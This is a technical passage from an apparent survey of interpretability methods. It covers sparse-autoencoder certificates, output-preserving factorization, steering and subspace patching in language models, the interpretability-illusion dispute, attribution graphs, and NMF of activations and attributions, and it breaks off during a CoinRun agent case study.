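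The proxy is the model with the reconstruction in place, restricted to a pool of components. The pool contains every component that was active somewhere in a separate calibration text. $\eta$ is the probability that a new input needs a component from outside the pool. $\epsilon$ is the reconstruction loss gap, the average absolute difference between the original model's loss and its loss with an unrestricted reconstruction in place.

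The proof gets the bound by adding the changes in loss from two steps. Replacing the activation with the unrestricted reconstruction changes the average loss by at most $\epsilon$. Restricting the reconstruction to the pool changes the loss only when an input's reconstruction uses a component outside the pool, which happens with probability $\eta$ and changes the loss by at most $\Delta$. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal measure the terms on held-out text and add a margin that shrinks as the sample grows. They call the certificate informative if it is below the loss of uniform guessing, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B.

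The original Llama model has a loss of 5.29 bits. The last column below shows the value the bound approaches with unlimited test data.

| Layer | Proxy loss (bits) | Loss gap $\epsilon$ (bits) | Same top prediction as the original | Bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 1% | 26.29 |
| 8 | 15.15 | 9.86 | 0% | 25.24 |
| 12 | 12.13 | 6.84 | 15% | 19.32 |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 18% | 17.05 |
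| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 36% | 12.52 |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 47% | 10.72 |
| 28 | 7.84 | 2.56 | 50% | 10.55 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 67% | 7.17 |

The certificate is informative from layer 20 onwards. To find out why late layers do better, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared the original and the substituted model after each further block. Late reconstructions started closer to the original and their errors hardly grew, while errors from early layers grew severely within one or two blocks. In GPT-2 the layers differed much less, so depth does not always matter. The test may also have contributed to the near-total failure in the early Llama layers, because it limited the autoencoder to 64 active components whether or not it had been trained with that limit.

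Passing this test is easy. The proxy's loss already includes the damage done by the reconstruction, and the bound then adds $\epsilon$, which is nearly the same damage again. If $\eta$ is negligible, the certificate is informative whenever

$$5.29 + 2\epsilon < 16.97,$$

that is, whenever the average damage is below about 5.8 bits per token. A loss of 5.8 bits means that the probability given to the correct token typically falls by a factor of more than 50. Layer 20 passes, although the substituted model has a different top prediction on almost two thirds of tokens. The separate terms and the agreement rates therefore tell an analyst more than the verdict does.

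Separating the terms lets an analyst distinguish a pool that is too small from a dictionary that reconstructs badly. For layer 30, $\eta$ fell from 0.25 to 0.003 when the calibration text grew from 280,000 tokens to eight times that, while the reconstruction loss gap barely changed.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal limit their claim to predictive behaviour and say that the certificate does not cover the meaning or causal role of individual components. When they shuffled the dictionary so that each coefficient multiplied the wrong component, the loss gap rose substantially in all three models they tested. They note that a dictionary nobody could interpret might be just as sensitive to shuffling.

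### Training for preserved outputs

If reconstruction error is the wrong target, the decomposition can be trained to preserve the network's outputs. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) suggested this after finding that replacing activations with their reconstructions lost information. Later "end-to-end" autoencoders add a term to the training loss, the KL divergence between the network's original predictions and its predictions with the reconstruction in place.

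Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, do the same for NMF in image classifiers. They minimize

$$\tfrac12\lVert A - UF\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\text{KL}\big(p(A)\,\Vert\,p(UF)\big), \qquad U, F \ge 0,$$

where $p(A)$ and $p(UF)$ are the classifier's predictions from the original and the reconstructed activations. To show why the second term is necessary, they took pictures that ResNet-34 had classified correctly and ran its last step on reconstructions from CRAFT, an existing NMF method. For pictures of trains, only 40% of the answers were still correct. With FACE, accuracy remained at 100% in every category they plotted.

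On the COCO photographs, FACE reduced the KL divergence from 0.60 to 0.46 with almost the same reconstruction error as CRAFT (0.462 and 0.457). ICE, another NMF method, had a much lower error of 0.308 but a KL divergence of 0.596, so its better reconstruction did not preserve the classifier's predictions better. Giving the KL term too much weight made FACE's results worse on two of the three datasets, where removing its most important components then affected the classifier less.

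The extra term forces the reconstruction to keep the information the last step uses. Bhusal and colleagues say that it aligns the components with the classifier's reasoning, but both terms of the loss depend on $U$ and $F$ only through their product. Preserving outputs therefore cannot distinguish between different non-negative factors with the same product, such as the two factorizations of the table with rows $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$. For a picture of a rabbit, CRAFT ranks the head first and FACE ranks the fur first, but FACE's lower KL divergence alone does not establish that ResNet-34 relies on fur. Preserving outputs also tests little of the network's mechanism, since only a linear map and a softmax remain after this point.

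Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, aims to preserve the predictions of linear readouts, which analysts often fit to activations to see whether some property is present. Deshpande fits readouts separately to the original activations and to the reconstruction, using the same random targets, and penalizes differences between their predictions. In three pairs of autoencoders for GPT-2, this reduced the differences on new data by 10.6–11.4% without increasing reconstruction error.

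A newly fitted readout can recover information from a reconstruction even when the network's own later layers cannot. If we rotate the activation $(10z_1, z_2)$ by 90 degrees to get $(-z_2, 10z_1)$, a new readout can recover $z_2$ from the first coordinate, but the network still reads the second coordinate and gets $10z_1$ instead of $z_2$. Deshpande therefore also keeps ordinary reconstruction error in the training loss.

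An objective that improves predictions on average can still harm a particular behaviour. On ordinary web text, GPT-2's predictions were slightly closer to the originals with the new reconstructions than with standard ones. But its accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on a test of whether it names the right person in sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". In a separate comparison on Pythia-160M, the new autoencoder's components were also slightly worse at detecting known concepts.

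Output-preserving objectives do fix one mechanistic error. In the example $h = (10z_1, z_2)$ with output $y = z_2$, they would keep the second axis instead of the first, so the decomposition would no longer omit the direction that the network uses. They do not ensure that the network's steps happen in the right place, just as a transcoder can match outputs by another route. In the hand-built network for (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), an autoencoder for the four first-layer values could have a single component that already applies the second layer's formula,

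$$u = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1), \qquad (\hat e, \hat f, \hat g, \hat h) = (2u, 0, 0, 0).$$

When both XORs are true, $u = 1$ and the second layer returns $\text{ReLU}(2-1) = 1$. Otherwise $u = 0$ and it returns 0. The output is correct on all 16 inputs, with only one component active on four of them. But the encoder has computed the AND itself, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that the first layer already contains the final answer. The reconstruction error would reveal the problem, because on one of those four inputs the true values are $(1,0,1,0)$ and the autoencoder returns $(2,0,0,0)$. Training on both objectives increases the penalty for this kind of shortcut, but whether it prevents the shortcut depends on how the analyst weights them against sparsity.

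## Changing components inside language models

Replacing an activation with its reconstruction tests all the components at once. To find out what one component does, an analyst has to change that component and leave the rest of the activation alone. If $f$ is the component's direction (of length one), $u$ its coefficient and $h$ the activation, the usual interventions are:

| Intervention | New activation |
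|---|---|
| Ablation | $h - u f$ |
| Steering | $h + \alpha f$, with a strength $\alpha$ that the analyst chooses |
| Subspace patching | $h + (f\cdot h' - f\cdot h)\,f$, where $h'$ is the activation on another input |

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates patching with the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The analyst runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" but replaces part of an activation with the same part from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model outputs "Paris", that part of the activation seems to encode the landmark's location. Patching uses only values that occur on real inputs, but the patched value and the rest of the activation may never occur together on a real input.

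An effect on the output is not enough to show that the network uses a component. A convincing test also compares the effect of changing the component with the effect of changing its complement, which is everything else in the activation. In the earlier example $h = (10z_1, z_2)$ with output $y = z_2$, removing the second coordinate shows that the output depends on it, and removing only the first shows that the output depends on nothing else in $h$.

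A large enough push in almost any direction will disturb a network, so the test also needs pushes of equal size in random directions. For example, pushing along the leading principal components in GPT-2's final layer changes the output, but random pushes change it five times as much. Only this comparison shows how insensitive the output is to the leading components. The analyst should also measure side effects, because a component that changes every behaviour does not explain any particular one.

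### Removing the leading modes or all the others

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three language models a prompt with ten labelled words and, on some runs, added a vector for a concept to the activation at one of those words. The model had to name the altered position or answer "none". The text was identical with and without the injection, so the model could get the answer only from its own activations. As a control, the team also injected random vectors of the same length. The models located these less often than the 10% expected from guessing, so the size of the disturbance does not explain their success with concepts.

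The team found 32 attention heads in each model that influence whether it reports a change. An injection alters the vectors that these heads collect from each position. Let the matrix $M$ hold those changes, with one column per position, and let $a$ be the head's attention weights. The singular value decomposition splits the resulting change in the head's output into modes,

$$Ma = \sum_k \mu_k\,(x_k\cdot a)\,y_k,$$

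where $\mu_k$ is the size of a mode, $x_k$ its pattern over positions and $y_k$ its direction in the output. As in PCA, the directions are orthogonal and the largest modes come first. Zou and colleagues subtracted the five leading modes from all 32 heads, then in separate runs subtracted all the other modes, or all of them. The table shows how often the models named the correct position, for concepts that they locate well.

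| Model | Nothing removed | Five leading modes removed | All other modes removed | All modes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 5.1% | 44.6% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3% | 57.4% | 67.1% | 54.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.7% | 13.5% | 81.2% | 13.9% |

In every model, removing the five leading modes did most or all of the damage of removing everything, while removing the others cost less than four percentage points. The two removals are not equally large, because the leading modes also make up more of the heads' output. Llama comes closest to a fair comparison. There the leading modes hold 53% of the squared length of the output change and the others hold 47%, yet accuracy fell by 12 points in one case and by 2 in the other. (Llama still located more than half of the injections with all the modes gone, so much of its ability must depend on something else.)

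After the removal, Qwen named a position, correct or not, on only 7% of runs, down from 50%. The modes therefore seem to support reporting that something changed, which largely explains the drop in correct positions. Because Zou and colleagues computed new modes for every run and every head, their result shows that a few directions are enough on each run, but not that the same directions recur across runs, as the components of a dictionary are supposed to.

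### Steering with groups of neurons

Shafran and colleagues tested whether semi-NMF components of MLP activations can steer a model. First they checked that the components respond to what their descriptions say. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, described each component from the texts on which it was strongest, then wrote five sentences about the described concept and five neutral ones. For each sentence, the researchers took the highest cosine between the component and the activation at any token. The detection score is

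$$\log\frac{\text{average over the concept sentences}}{\text{average over the neutral sentences}}.$$

More than 75% of the components had a positive score across the layers shown for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and the results for GPT-2 Small were similar. The scores were about as good as those of large public sparse autoencoders and better than those of autoencoders with the same number of components and the same training data. However, a positive score is a weak test, since a component unrelated to its description would probably pass about half the time.

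For the steering test, the researchers amplified one of 100 components while Llama and Gemma continued the words "I think that". They tried both signs of the component at seven strengths, with eight continuations each, and set the strengths by how far the model's predictions moved. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 on fluency. On 50 examples, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.8 with human ratings.

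The semi-NMF components outperformed both kinds of sparse autoencoder in every layer tested. They often matched or exceeded difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral texts from the average on texts about the concept. Shafran and colleagues suggest that difference-in-means picks up unrelated content from its example texts, especially in early layers, where activations still mostly reflect individual tokens. Steering in early layers also tended to damage fluency, which kept the combined scores low even though concept scores were fairly high.

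The comparison between methods is more informative than the fact that steering worked. For later layers, the researchers described each component by the tokens its direction most promotes or suppresses when multiplied by the model's output weights. But adding any direction to the residual stream tends to promote the tokens that best match it. Successful steering in these layers shows that a component's promoted tokens share a recognizable theme, which is unusual for a random direction, but it does not show that the network uses the component on ordinary text. All the methods had this advantage in later layers, so it does not obviously favour semi-NMF.

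Choosing the best strength and sign for each component raises every method's score, even a useless method's. The main comparison doesn't include random directions as a baseline, so it doesn't measure how large this increase is. Such a baseline matters because Korznikov and colleagues' partly random dictionaries did about as well as fully trained ones on a causal editing test.

In a smaller experiment on GPT-2 Large, Shafran and colleagues measured side effects directly. They found components for the seven days of the week and separated the neurons common to all seven from those exclusive to one day. Amplifying the common neurons raised the raw scores (logits) of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's exclusive neurons raised that day's score and lowered almost all the others. Thursday's neurons, for example, raised "Thursday" by 4.5 and lowered "Saturday" by 1.7, but also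 raised "Wednesday" by 0.6. Tuesday's neurons raised "Tuesday" by only 0.5 and mainly lowered the other days' scores, by 2.2 to 3.3. This is good evidence that the groups can produce specific effects. To show that they are necessary for GPT-2's predictions, the researchers would have to remove them on texts where it predicts a day of the week.

### PCA on a steering benchmark

Shafran and colleagues left PCA out of their comparison because earlier studies had found it worse than sparse autoencoders. One of those studies, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), compared steering methods on 500 concepts in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model rated whether each steered answer expressed the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is. The researchers chose the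 steering strength on half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half, so that picking the best result would not inflate the score. They also scored how well each method detects the concept in text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
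| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, component chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

PCA did poorly at both, but the test used it in a way that doesn't suit it. The PCA direction was the first principal component of activations from texts that all express the concept. PCA subtracts the mean, which removes what these texts have in common and leaves only their differences. However, including texts without the concept did not significantly change the results, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The concept may account for less of the variance than other differences between the texts.

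The linear probe, a classifier trained to recognize the concept, detected it almost perfectly but steered slightly worse than PCA. Choosing a sparse autoencoder component that detected the concept better did not improve steering. A component can therefore reliably indicate that a concept is present but have little ability to produce it.

Poor labels may partly explain the low scores of sparse autoencoders. Wu and colleagues took the concept names from automatic descriptions, which tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract patterns. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which tests Gemma-2-9B on text from Stack Exchange forums, argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

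### Reading a steering vector with a sparse autoencoder

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, show that applying a sparse autoencoder directly to a good steering vector gives misleading results about what the vector contains. They built a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, from 340 pairs of prompts for Gemma-2-2B. The prompts in each pair end with opposite answers to the same question, and the vector is the average difference between their activations.

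If the autoencoder describes both activations correctly, the difference for one pair is

$$h_+ - h_- = \sum_k (u_k^+ - u_k^-)\,f_k.$$

Every component that is stronger on the negative prompt has a negative coefficient. These components made up 51.2% of those that were active on either kind of prompt. The autoencoder's encoder cannot return negative coefficients and sets them to zero, so about half of the relevant components seem to play no part.

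A missing negative coefficient can also reappear as a positive one somewhere else. One component was strong on the negative prompts and absent from the positive ones, so the steering vector pointed away from it. The dictionary also had a component that was almost never active on either kind of prompt, with a cosine of −0.82 to the first. Suppose the steering vector is $-f_1$ and $f_1\cdot f_2 = -0.82$. Then

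$$f_2\cdot(-f_1) = 0.82,$$

and an encoder that measures along $f_2$ reports it as strongly present. The analyst would conclude that steering adds $f_2$, when it removes $f_1$. NMF and semi-NMF also forbid negative coefficients, so they would have the same difficulty with differences between activations. PCA would not.

Another problem is that steering vectors are not activations. Gemma's activations all share a large part, which the encoder's constant terms $b_{\text{in}}$ compensate for. Subtracting one activation from another removes the shared part, but the encoder still applies the constants. When Mayne and colleagues decomposed the corrigibility vector, the strongest component had a coefficient of 95. The same component was strongest when they decomposed a vector of zeros, with a coefficient of 89, so almost all of its strength came from the encoder. Making the steering vector longer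 does not restore the shared part. Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the positive and negative activations separately, then subtracting the coefficients. This allows negative coefficients and gives the encoder ordinary activations as input, but it adds the errors of two reconstructions.

### Finding where a model stores a variable

Localization benchmarks test whether a few components carry one variable and nothing else. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, the researcher writes a simple causal model of a task, such as one in which a city has a country, a continent and a language. As in Korznikov and colleagues' editing test, patching the components for "country" should change the network's answers about a city's country but not about its language. The score is the share of patches after which the network gives the answer the causal model predicts.

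PCA and sparse autoencoders get some help here from a mask, trained on the correct answers, that chooses which of their components to patch. The same kind of mask can choose among the activation's original dimensions. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the directions themselves so that patching them produces the predicted answers. The table gives average scores across the layers of Gemma-2, in per cent.

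| What the analyst patches | Multiple choice: position of the answer | City: continent | City: country | City: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained with DAS | 76 | 75 | 57 | 62 |
| Selected plain dimensions | 63 | 66 | 53 | 54 |
| Selected principal components | 64 | 63 | 47 | 50 |
| Selected autoencoder components | 54 | 64 | 49 | 53 |
| The whole activation | 43 | 48 | 49 | 45 |

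On the city questions, the baseline of patching the whole activation cannot do well, because it changes every attribute and half of the questions ask about one that should not change. Principal components did no better than this baseline when the attribute was a city's country. Overall, neither PCA nor sparse autoencoders improved on the plain dimensions. PCA did much better than the autoencoder at finding the position of the answer, but much worse on another set of multiple-choice questions, where it scored 57 to the autoencoder's 73 for the answer itself. That set had only about 100 training examples, which *MIB* suggests was too few for good principal components.

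These results concern particular ways of choosing components, and newer methods have done better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which collected entries to the same benchmark, reports substantial gains from nonlinear methods. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activations by their local geometry instead of one set of directions for the whole space. Its method outperformed both PCA and sparse autoencoders on localization when used with the same kind of mask. PCA may therefore do worse partly because it uses a single low-dimensional subspace for all inputs.

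### The dispute over subspace patching

DAS usually does best on these benchmarks, but it searches for directions with the desired effect. It may find one that has the effect when patched but plays no part in the network's normal computation. Makelov and colleagues construct such a case with a linear network that copies its input:

$$x \;\mapsto\; h = (x,\,0,\,x) \;\mapsto\; y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

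The output does not depend on $h_1$, although $h_1$ varies with the input. The output would react strongly to $h_2$, but $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it is zero on every input. The signal travels through $h_3$. Now take the direction that combines the unread coordinate with the dormant one, $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, and patch it from a run with input $x'$ into a run with input $x$. The result is

$$h = \Big(\tfrac{x+x'}2,\ \tfrac{x'-x}2,\ x\Big), \qquad y = 2\cdot\tfrac{x'-x}2 + x = x'.$$

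With $x=1$ and $x'=5$, the patch changes $h$ from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$ and the output from 1 to 5. Patching $h_3$ has the same effect on the output. The unread coordinate differs between the two inputs, and the patch uses that difference to change the dormant coordinate, which changes the output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2. The model again has to finish sentences in which Mary and John go somewhere and John gives something to the other person. The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. An earlier study had traced this behaviour to attention heads before and after the eighth layer's MLP and found no important role for the MLP itself. The MLP's 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on its output and can supply the unread directions to combine with dormant ones.

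The researchers used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names and patched it between sentences with opposite orders. They measured what percentage of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. At 100%, the two names are equally likely on average.

| What they patched | Neurons of the eighth MLP | Residual stream after it |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The direction found by DAS | 47% | 141% |
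| That direction without its unread part | 14% | 128% |

In the MLP, patching along the learned direction removed nearly half of the preference, while patching the whole layer slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect vanished when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of it that has no effect on the layer's output. The direction in the residual stream lost little of its effect in the same test. They consider that direction a faithful description of how GPT-2 represents the order of names, and call the MLP direction an interpretability illusion.

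Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that good explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion. In the toy network, everyone agrees that $h_3$ carries the signal. The output weights are $(0,2,1)$, so the part of $h_3$'s direction, $(0,0,1)$, that affects the output is $(0,0.4,0.2)$, and the part that doesn't is $(0,-0.4,0.8)$. They calculate that patching with only the part that affects the output keeps 20% of the effect. With $x=1$ and $x'=5$, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test the correct direction would be an illusion too.

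The 20% figure comes from using the read part at its reduced length, whereas subspace patching normally uses a direction of length one. With the unit-length direction $(0,2,1)/\sqrt5$, the patch keeps the whole effect and $h_3$ passes the test. But the combined direction $v$ then passes too, because this network's output depends on only one direction and the read part of any vector lies along it. At reduced length, $v$ keeps 40% of the effect, twice as much as $h_3$. The test cannot identify the right direction in the toy network at either length, so the objection holds. It is weaker for GPT-2, where the MLP's output depends on up to 768 directions and the test did distinguish the two locations.

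Wu, Geiger and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". They argue that the toy network copies its input in more than one way, as in $x - x + x$, and that patching reveals one of the copies. This fits the results of patching $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ and $h_3$, which change the output by $x'-x$, $-(x'-x)$ and $x'-x$ respectively. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since rotating the hidden space can make $v$ the faithful direction. But in GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are different parts of the network. They also find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating layers contains two copies of the signal that cancel.

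The two groups also disagree about whether the GPT-2 effect is large enough to matter. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who report accuracies of around 85% in their own work, regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a network often contribute to one decision, and that three contributions of this size would be enough to change it. Even if they are right, the whole-layer result of −8% suggests that GPT-2 gets no such contribution from this MLP in normal use.

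### How a part can exceed the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a more general account of this comparison. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the activations on two inputs, and let $w$ be the slope of the output with respect to the activation. If the output is roughly linear between them, patching a direction $d$ of length one changes the output by $(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$. For any complete set of perpendicular directions,

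$$\sum_j (w\cdot d_j)(d_j\cdot\Delta) = w\cdot\Delta,$$

which is the effect of patching the whole activation. A part can exceed the whole only if the remaining parts push the output back. In GPT-2's MLP, the learned direction had an effect of 47% and the whole had −8%, so the complement must account for about −55% in this approximation.

Patching a part of an activation can change the output more than patching the whole activation, but this does not mean that the part isolates the concept better. Suppose the activations for two inputs differ by $\Delta = (1,0)$, and the output is linear in the activation with gradient $w = (1,1)$. Patching the whole activation changes the output by 1, and so does patching along $\Delta$. Patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ changes it by 1.21, because this also moves the activation along the second coordinate, where the two inputs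 do not differ. Patching along the direction perpendicular to the halfway direction changes the output by −0.21. A method that selects for larger effects will therefore choose the halfway direction over $\Delta$.

On movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, distributed alignment search (DAS) found a direction in the last layer where patching had three times the effect of replacing the whole input. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the true effect instead of making the counterfactual answer as likely as possible. They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole activation alongside the effect of patching any part of it.

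PCA, NMF and ordinary sparse autoencoders choose their components without measuring the effect of an intervention, so their training does not reward this excess. But an analyst who tries thousands of components and reports the one with the largest effect reintroduces the problem. Comparing a component's effect with that of the whole activation also does not catch every case. In the toy network, patching $v$ and patching the whole activation both change the output by $x'-x$, and patching the complement of $v$ does nothing, so $v$ looks both necessary and sufficient. Patching $h_1$ and $h_2$ together reveals the problem, because it has no effect even though $v$ lies in the subspace they span.

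### Checking attribution graphs in the original model

Perturbations can also test a description with many components. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic drew attribution graphs for the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced the graphs through a cross-layer transcoder, which can reach the right output while skipping steps that the model performs, so they changed groups of components in Claude itself and checked whether later components and the final answer changed as the graph predicted.

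One prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, components for Dallas activate components for Texas, which combine with components for "capital" to produce "Austin". Suppressing the Texas group in Claude made "Austin" less likely, and suppressing different groups affected later ones largely as expected from the graph. Replacing the Texas components with California components from a similar prompt about Oakland made Claude answer "Sacramento".

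The replacement is a demanding test because it has to produce one particular new answer, which a random push of the same size would be very unlikely to produce. On its own, it shows that Claude can use a representation of the state at this point, and together with the suppression it is good evidence that Claude does so on this prompt. The evidence for attribution graphs in general is weaker. The researchers grouped the components by hand and often had to push them well past zero to get a clear effect, which suggests the groups capture only part of the mechanism. They also found that their methods gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples are more favourable than typical ones.

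## Case studies with non-negative factorization of activations and attributions

An attribution graph assigns each component a share of the credit for an output. The same calculation works for the components of any decomposition. Researchers who use non-negative factorization have relied on it since 2018, first to rank components they had already found and later to choose the components.

### How an output divides among components

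Let $g$ be the gradient of an output $y$ with respect to the activation $h$. To first order, the activation contributes $g\cdot h$ to the output. Splitting the activation into its reconstruction and the reconstruction error gives

$$g\cdot h = \sum_k u_k\,(g\cdot f_k) \;+\; g\cdot(h-\hat h).$$

Component $k$ receives $u_k\,(g\cdot f_k)$. The last term stays unassigned, because it comes from the part of the activation that the components leave out.

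The unassigned term can reveal a failure that explained variance does not show. In the example $h = (10z_1, z_2)$ with output $y = z_2$, the gradient is $(0,1)$. The first principal component explains 99% of the variance but has zero attribution, and the unassigned term is $z_2$, the entire output. An analyst who charts only the components' attributions would miss this. A small unassigned term is less informative, since positive and negative errors can cancel.

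When a factorization is ambiguous, its attributions are also ambiguous. For example, the table with rows $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ can have either the axes or its own rows as components. Suppose the output is $y = h_1 - h_2$. For the activation $(2,1)$, the attributions are 2 and −1 with the axes as components, and 1 and 0 with the rows. Both pairs sum to the output of 1, but an analyst would report two opposing influences using the axes and only one influence using the rows.

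The gradient describes the network only near the current activation. If $y = h_1h_2$ and $h = (1,1)$, then $g = (1,1)$ and $g\cdot h = 2$, although the output is 1. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the gradient along a straight line from zero to the activation:

$$\bar g = \int_0^1 \nabla y(\alpha h)\,d\alpha, \qquad \bar g\cdot h = y(h) - y(0).$$

For the product, $\bar g = (\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and each input gets half the credit. The total is now correct, but the split between inputs depends on the path. If we raise $h_1$ to 1 and then $h_2$, the output changes only during the second step, so $h_2$ gets all the credit.

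### Factoring activations or factoring attributions

An analyst can factor the activations and then attribute the output to the resulting components. Attribution then only ranks components that the factorization chose without regard to the output. Alternatively, the analyst can compute an attribution $g_ih_i$ for every neuron and factor the table of attributions. (FACE takes a middle course by factoring activations with an extra penalty for changed predictions.)

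In the two-dimensional example, the attributions are $(0, z_2)$. The first coordinate dominates the activations, but the network doesn't use it, so its attribution is zero and one component reproduces all the attributions. The attributions also don't depend on the arbitrary scale of the coordinates. If the network stores a coordinate at 100 times its size, the gradient with respect to it is 100 times smaller, so the product of activation and gradient is the same.

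The components of factorized attributions apply only to the output the analyst chose, and they are not directions in activation space. For example, an activation pattern $(1,2)$ with gradient $(3,1)$ appears in the attribution table as $(3,2)$. If the gradient changes between inputs, the same activation pattern appears in several different directions.

Negative numbers also need different treatment. NMF applies directly to activations that come out of a ReLU, and a component can still receive a negative attribution because $g\cdot f_k$ can have either sign. A table of attributions $R$ has negative entries from the start. The usual solution is to separate it into two non-negative tables, $R = R^+ - R^-$, and factor them on top of each other:

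$$\begin{pmatrix}R^+\\ R^-\end{pmatrix}\approx UF.$$

For example, the row $(3,-1)$ becomes two rows, $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Each input then has two coefficients for every component, one for raising the output and one for lowering it. Placing $R^+$ and $R^-$ side by side would instead give the single row $(3,0,0,1)$, so one component could combine a neuron that raises the output with another that lowers it.

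### Object parts and neuron groups

Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, factored activations without using attributions. The image classifiers they studied apply the same set of detectors, called channels, at every position of a coarse grid over the picture. They stacked the grids from a set of pictures into one table, with a row for each position in each picture and a column for each channel, and applied NMF with a few components. Each component's coefficients form a heat map over each picture.

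The heat maps often cover recognizable parts. On photographs of a gymnast, a single component covered most of her body. Two components separated her midsection from her limbs, three separated arms from legs, and a fourth covered the beam. For photographs of cows, Collins and colleagues named three components after looking at five of about 140 pictures, then compared the heat maps with hand-drawn outlines. The area shared by the heat map and the outline, divided by the total area they cover, was 41% for heads, 59% for neck and torso, and 22% for legs. A method trained on labelled parts scored 42%, 61% and 31%. Names based on five pictures therefore predicted quite well where the components would be active in the others.

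This is good evidence that the activations distinguish heads from legs, but not that the classifier recognizes cows by their heads, because the method doesn't use the classifier's output. Collins and colleagues present this as an advantage because it lets them also find objects for which the classifier has no category, such as the Taj Mahal.

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) related such components to the network's output. They used NMF to reduce one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet to a few "neuron groups" and computed each group's attribution with the gradient formula above. For example, with a photograph of a dog and a cat, six groups contributed 3.7, 3.8, −1.2, 0.7, −0.5 and −2.1 to the score for "Labrador retriever". The first two groups slightly lowered the score for "tiger cat", and the last two raised it. The six contributions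 to the Labrador score add up to 4.4, but without the unassigned term we can't tell how much of the activation's total contribution they cover.

According to the article, factoring activations emphasizes what the network detected, factoring gradients emphasizes what would change its behaviour, and factoring attributions emphasizes what caused its present behaviour. The article's own groups come from the activations for a single image and, by its own account, would not work well on another. An analyst therefore can't check a group's name against new images the way Collins and colleagues could.

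*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* ends with a section on whether to trust its displays. It acknowledges that many attribution methods seem unreliable and considers whether attribution itself is flawed, because an output can result from interactions that belong to no single input, as in the product $h_1h_2$. The authors think attribution is well justified between adjacent layers, where the mapping is nearly linear. For layers further apart, they rely on their experience that attributions to high-level features are more consistent than attributions to pixels. For attributions to image positions, they also replaced GoogLeNet's true gradients, which pooling steps made noisy, with a smoother version. The smoother gradients make the maps easier to read, but using them is another reason to test the maps by changing the network.

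### Blinding a CoinRun agent

In 2020, researchers carried out such a test on a network that plays CoinRun, a video game whose player runs right, avoids buzzsaws, moving enemies and lava, and collects a coin at the end. The game generates a new level every time. The network sees one frame of 64 by 64 pixels and has no memory, although a patch in the corner shows the player's velocity. It outputs probabilities for nine actions and a value estimate, which is roughly the chance of reaching the coin. After about two billion steps of training, it failed one level in 200.

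The researchers factored attributions of the value estimate to the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels. They built the table of attributions in four steps.

1. They sampled a few thousand frames from the agent's games.
2. For each frame, they used integrated gradients, with ten points along the line from zero, to attribute the value estimate to every channel at every position.
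3. They made each position in each frame a row and each channel a column.
4. They separated positive from negative attributions, stacked the two tables, and applied NMF.

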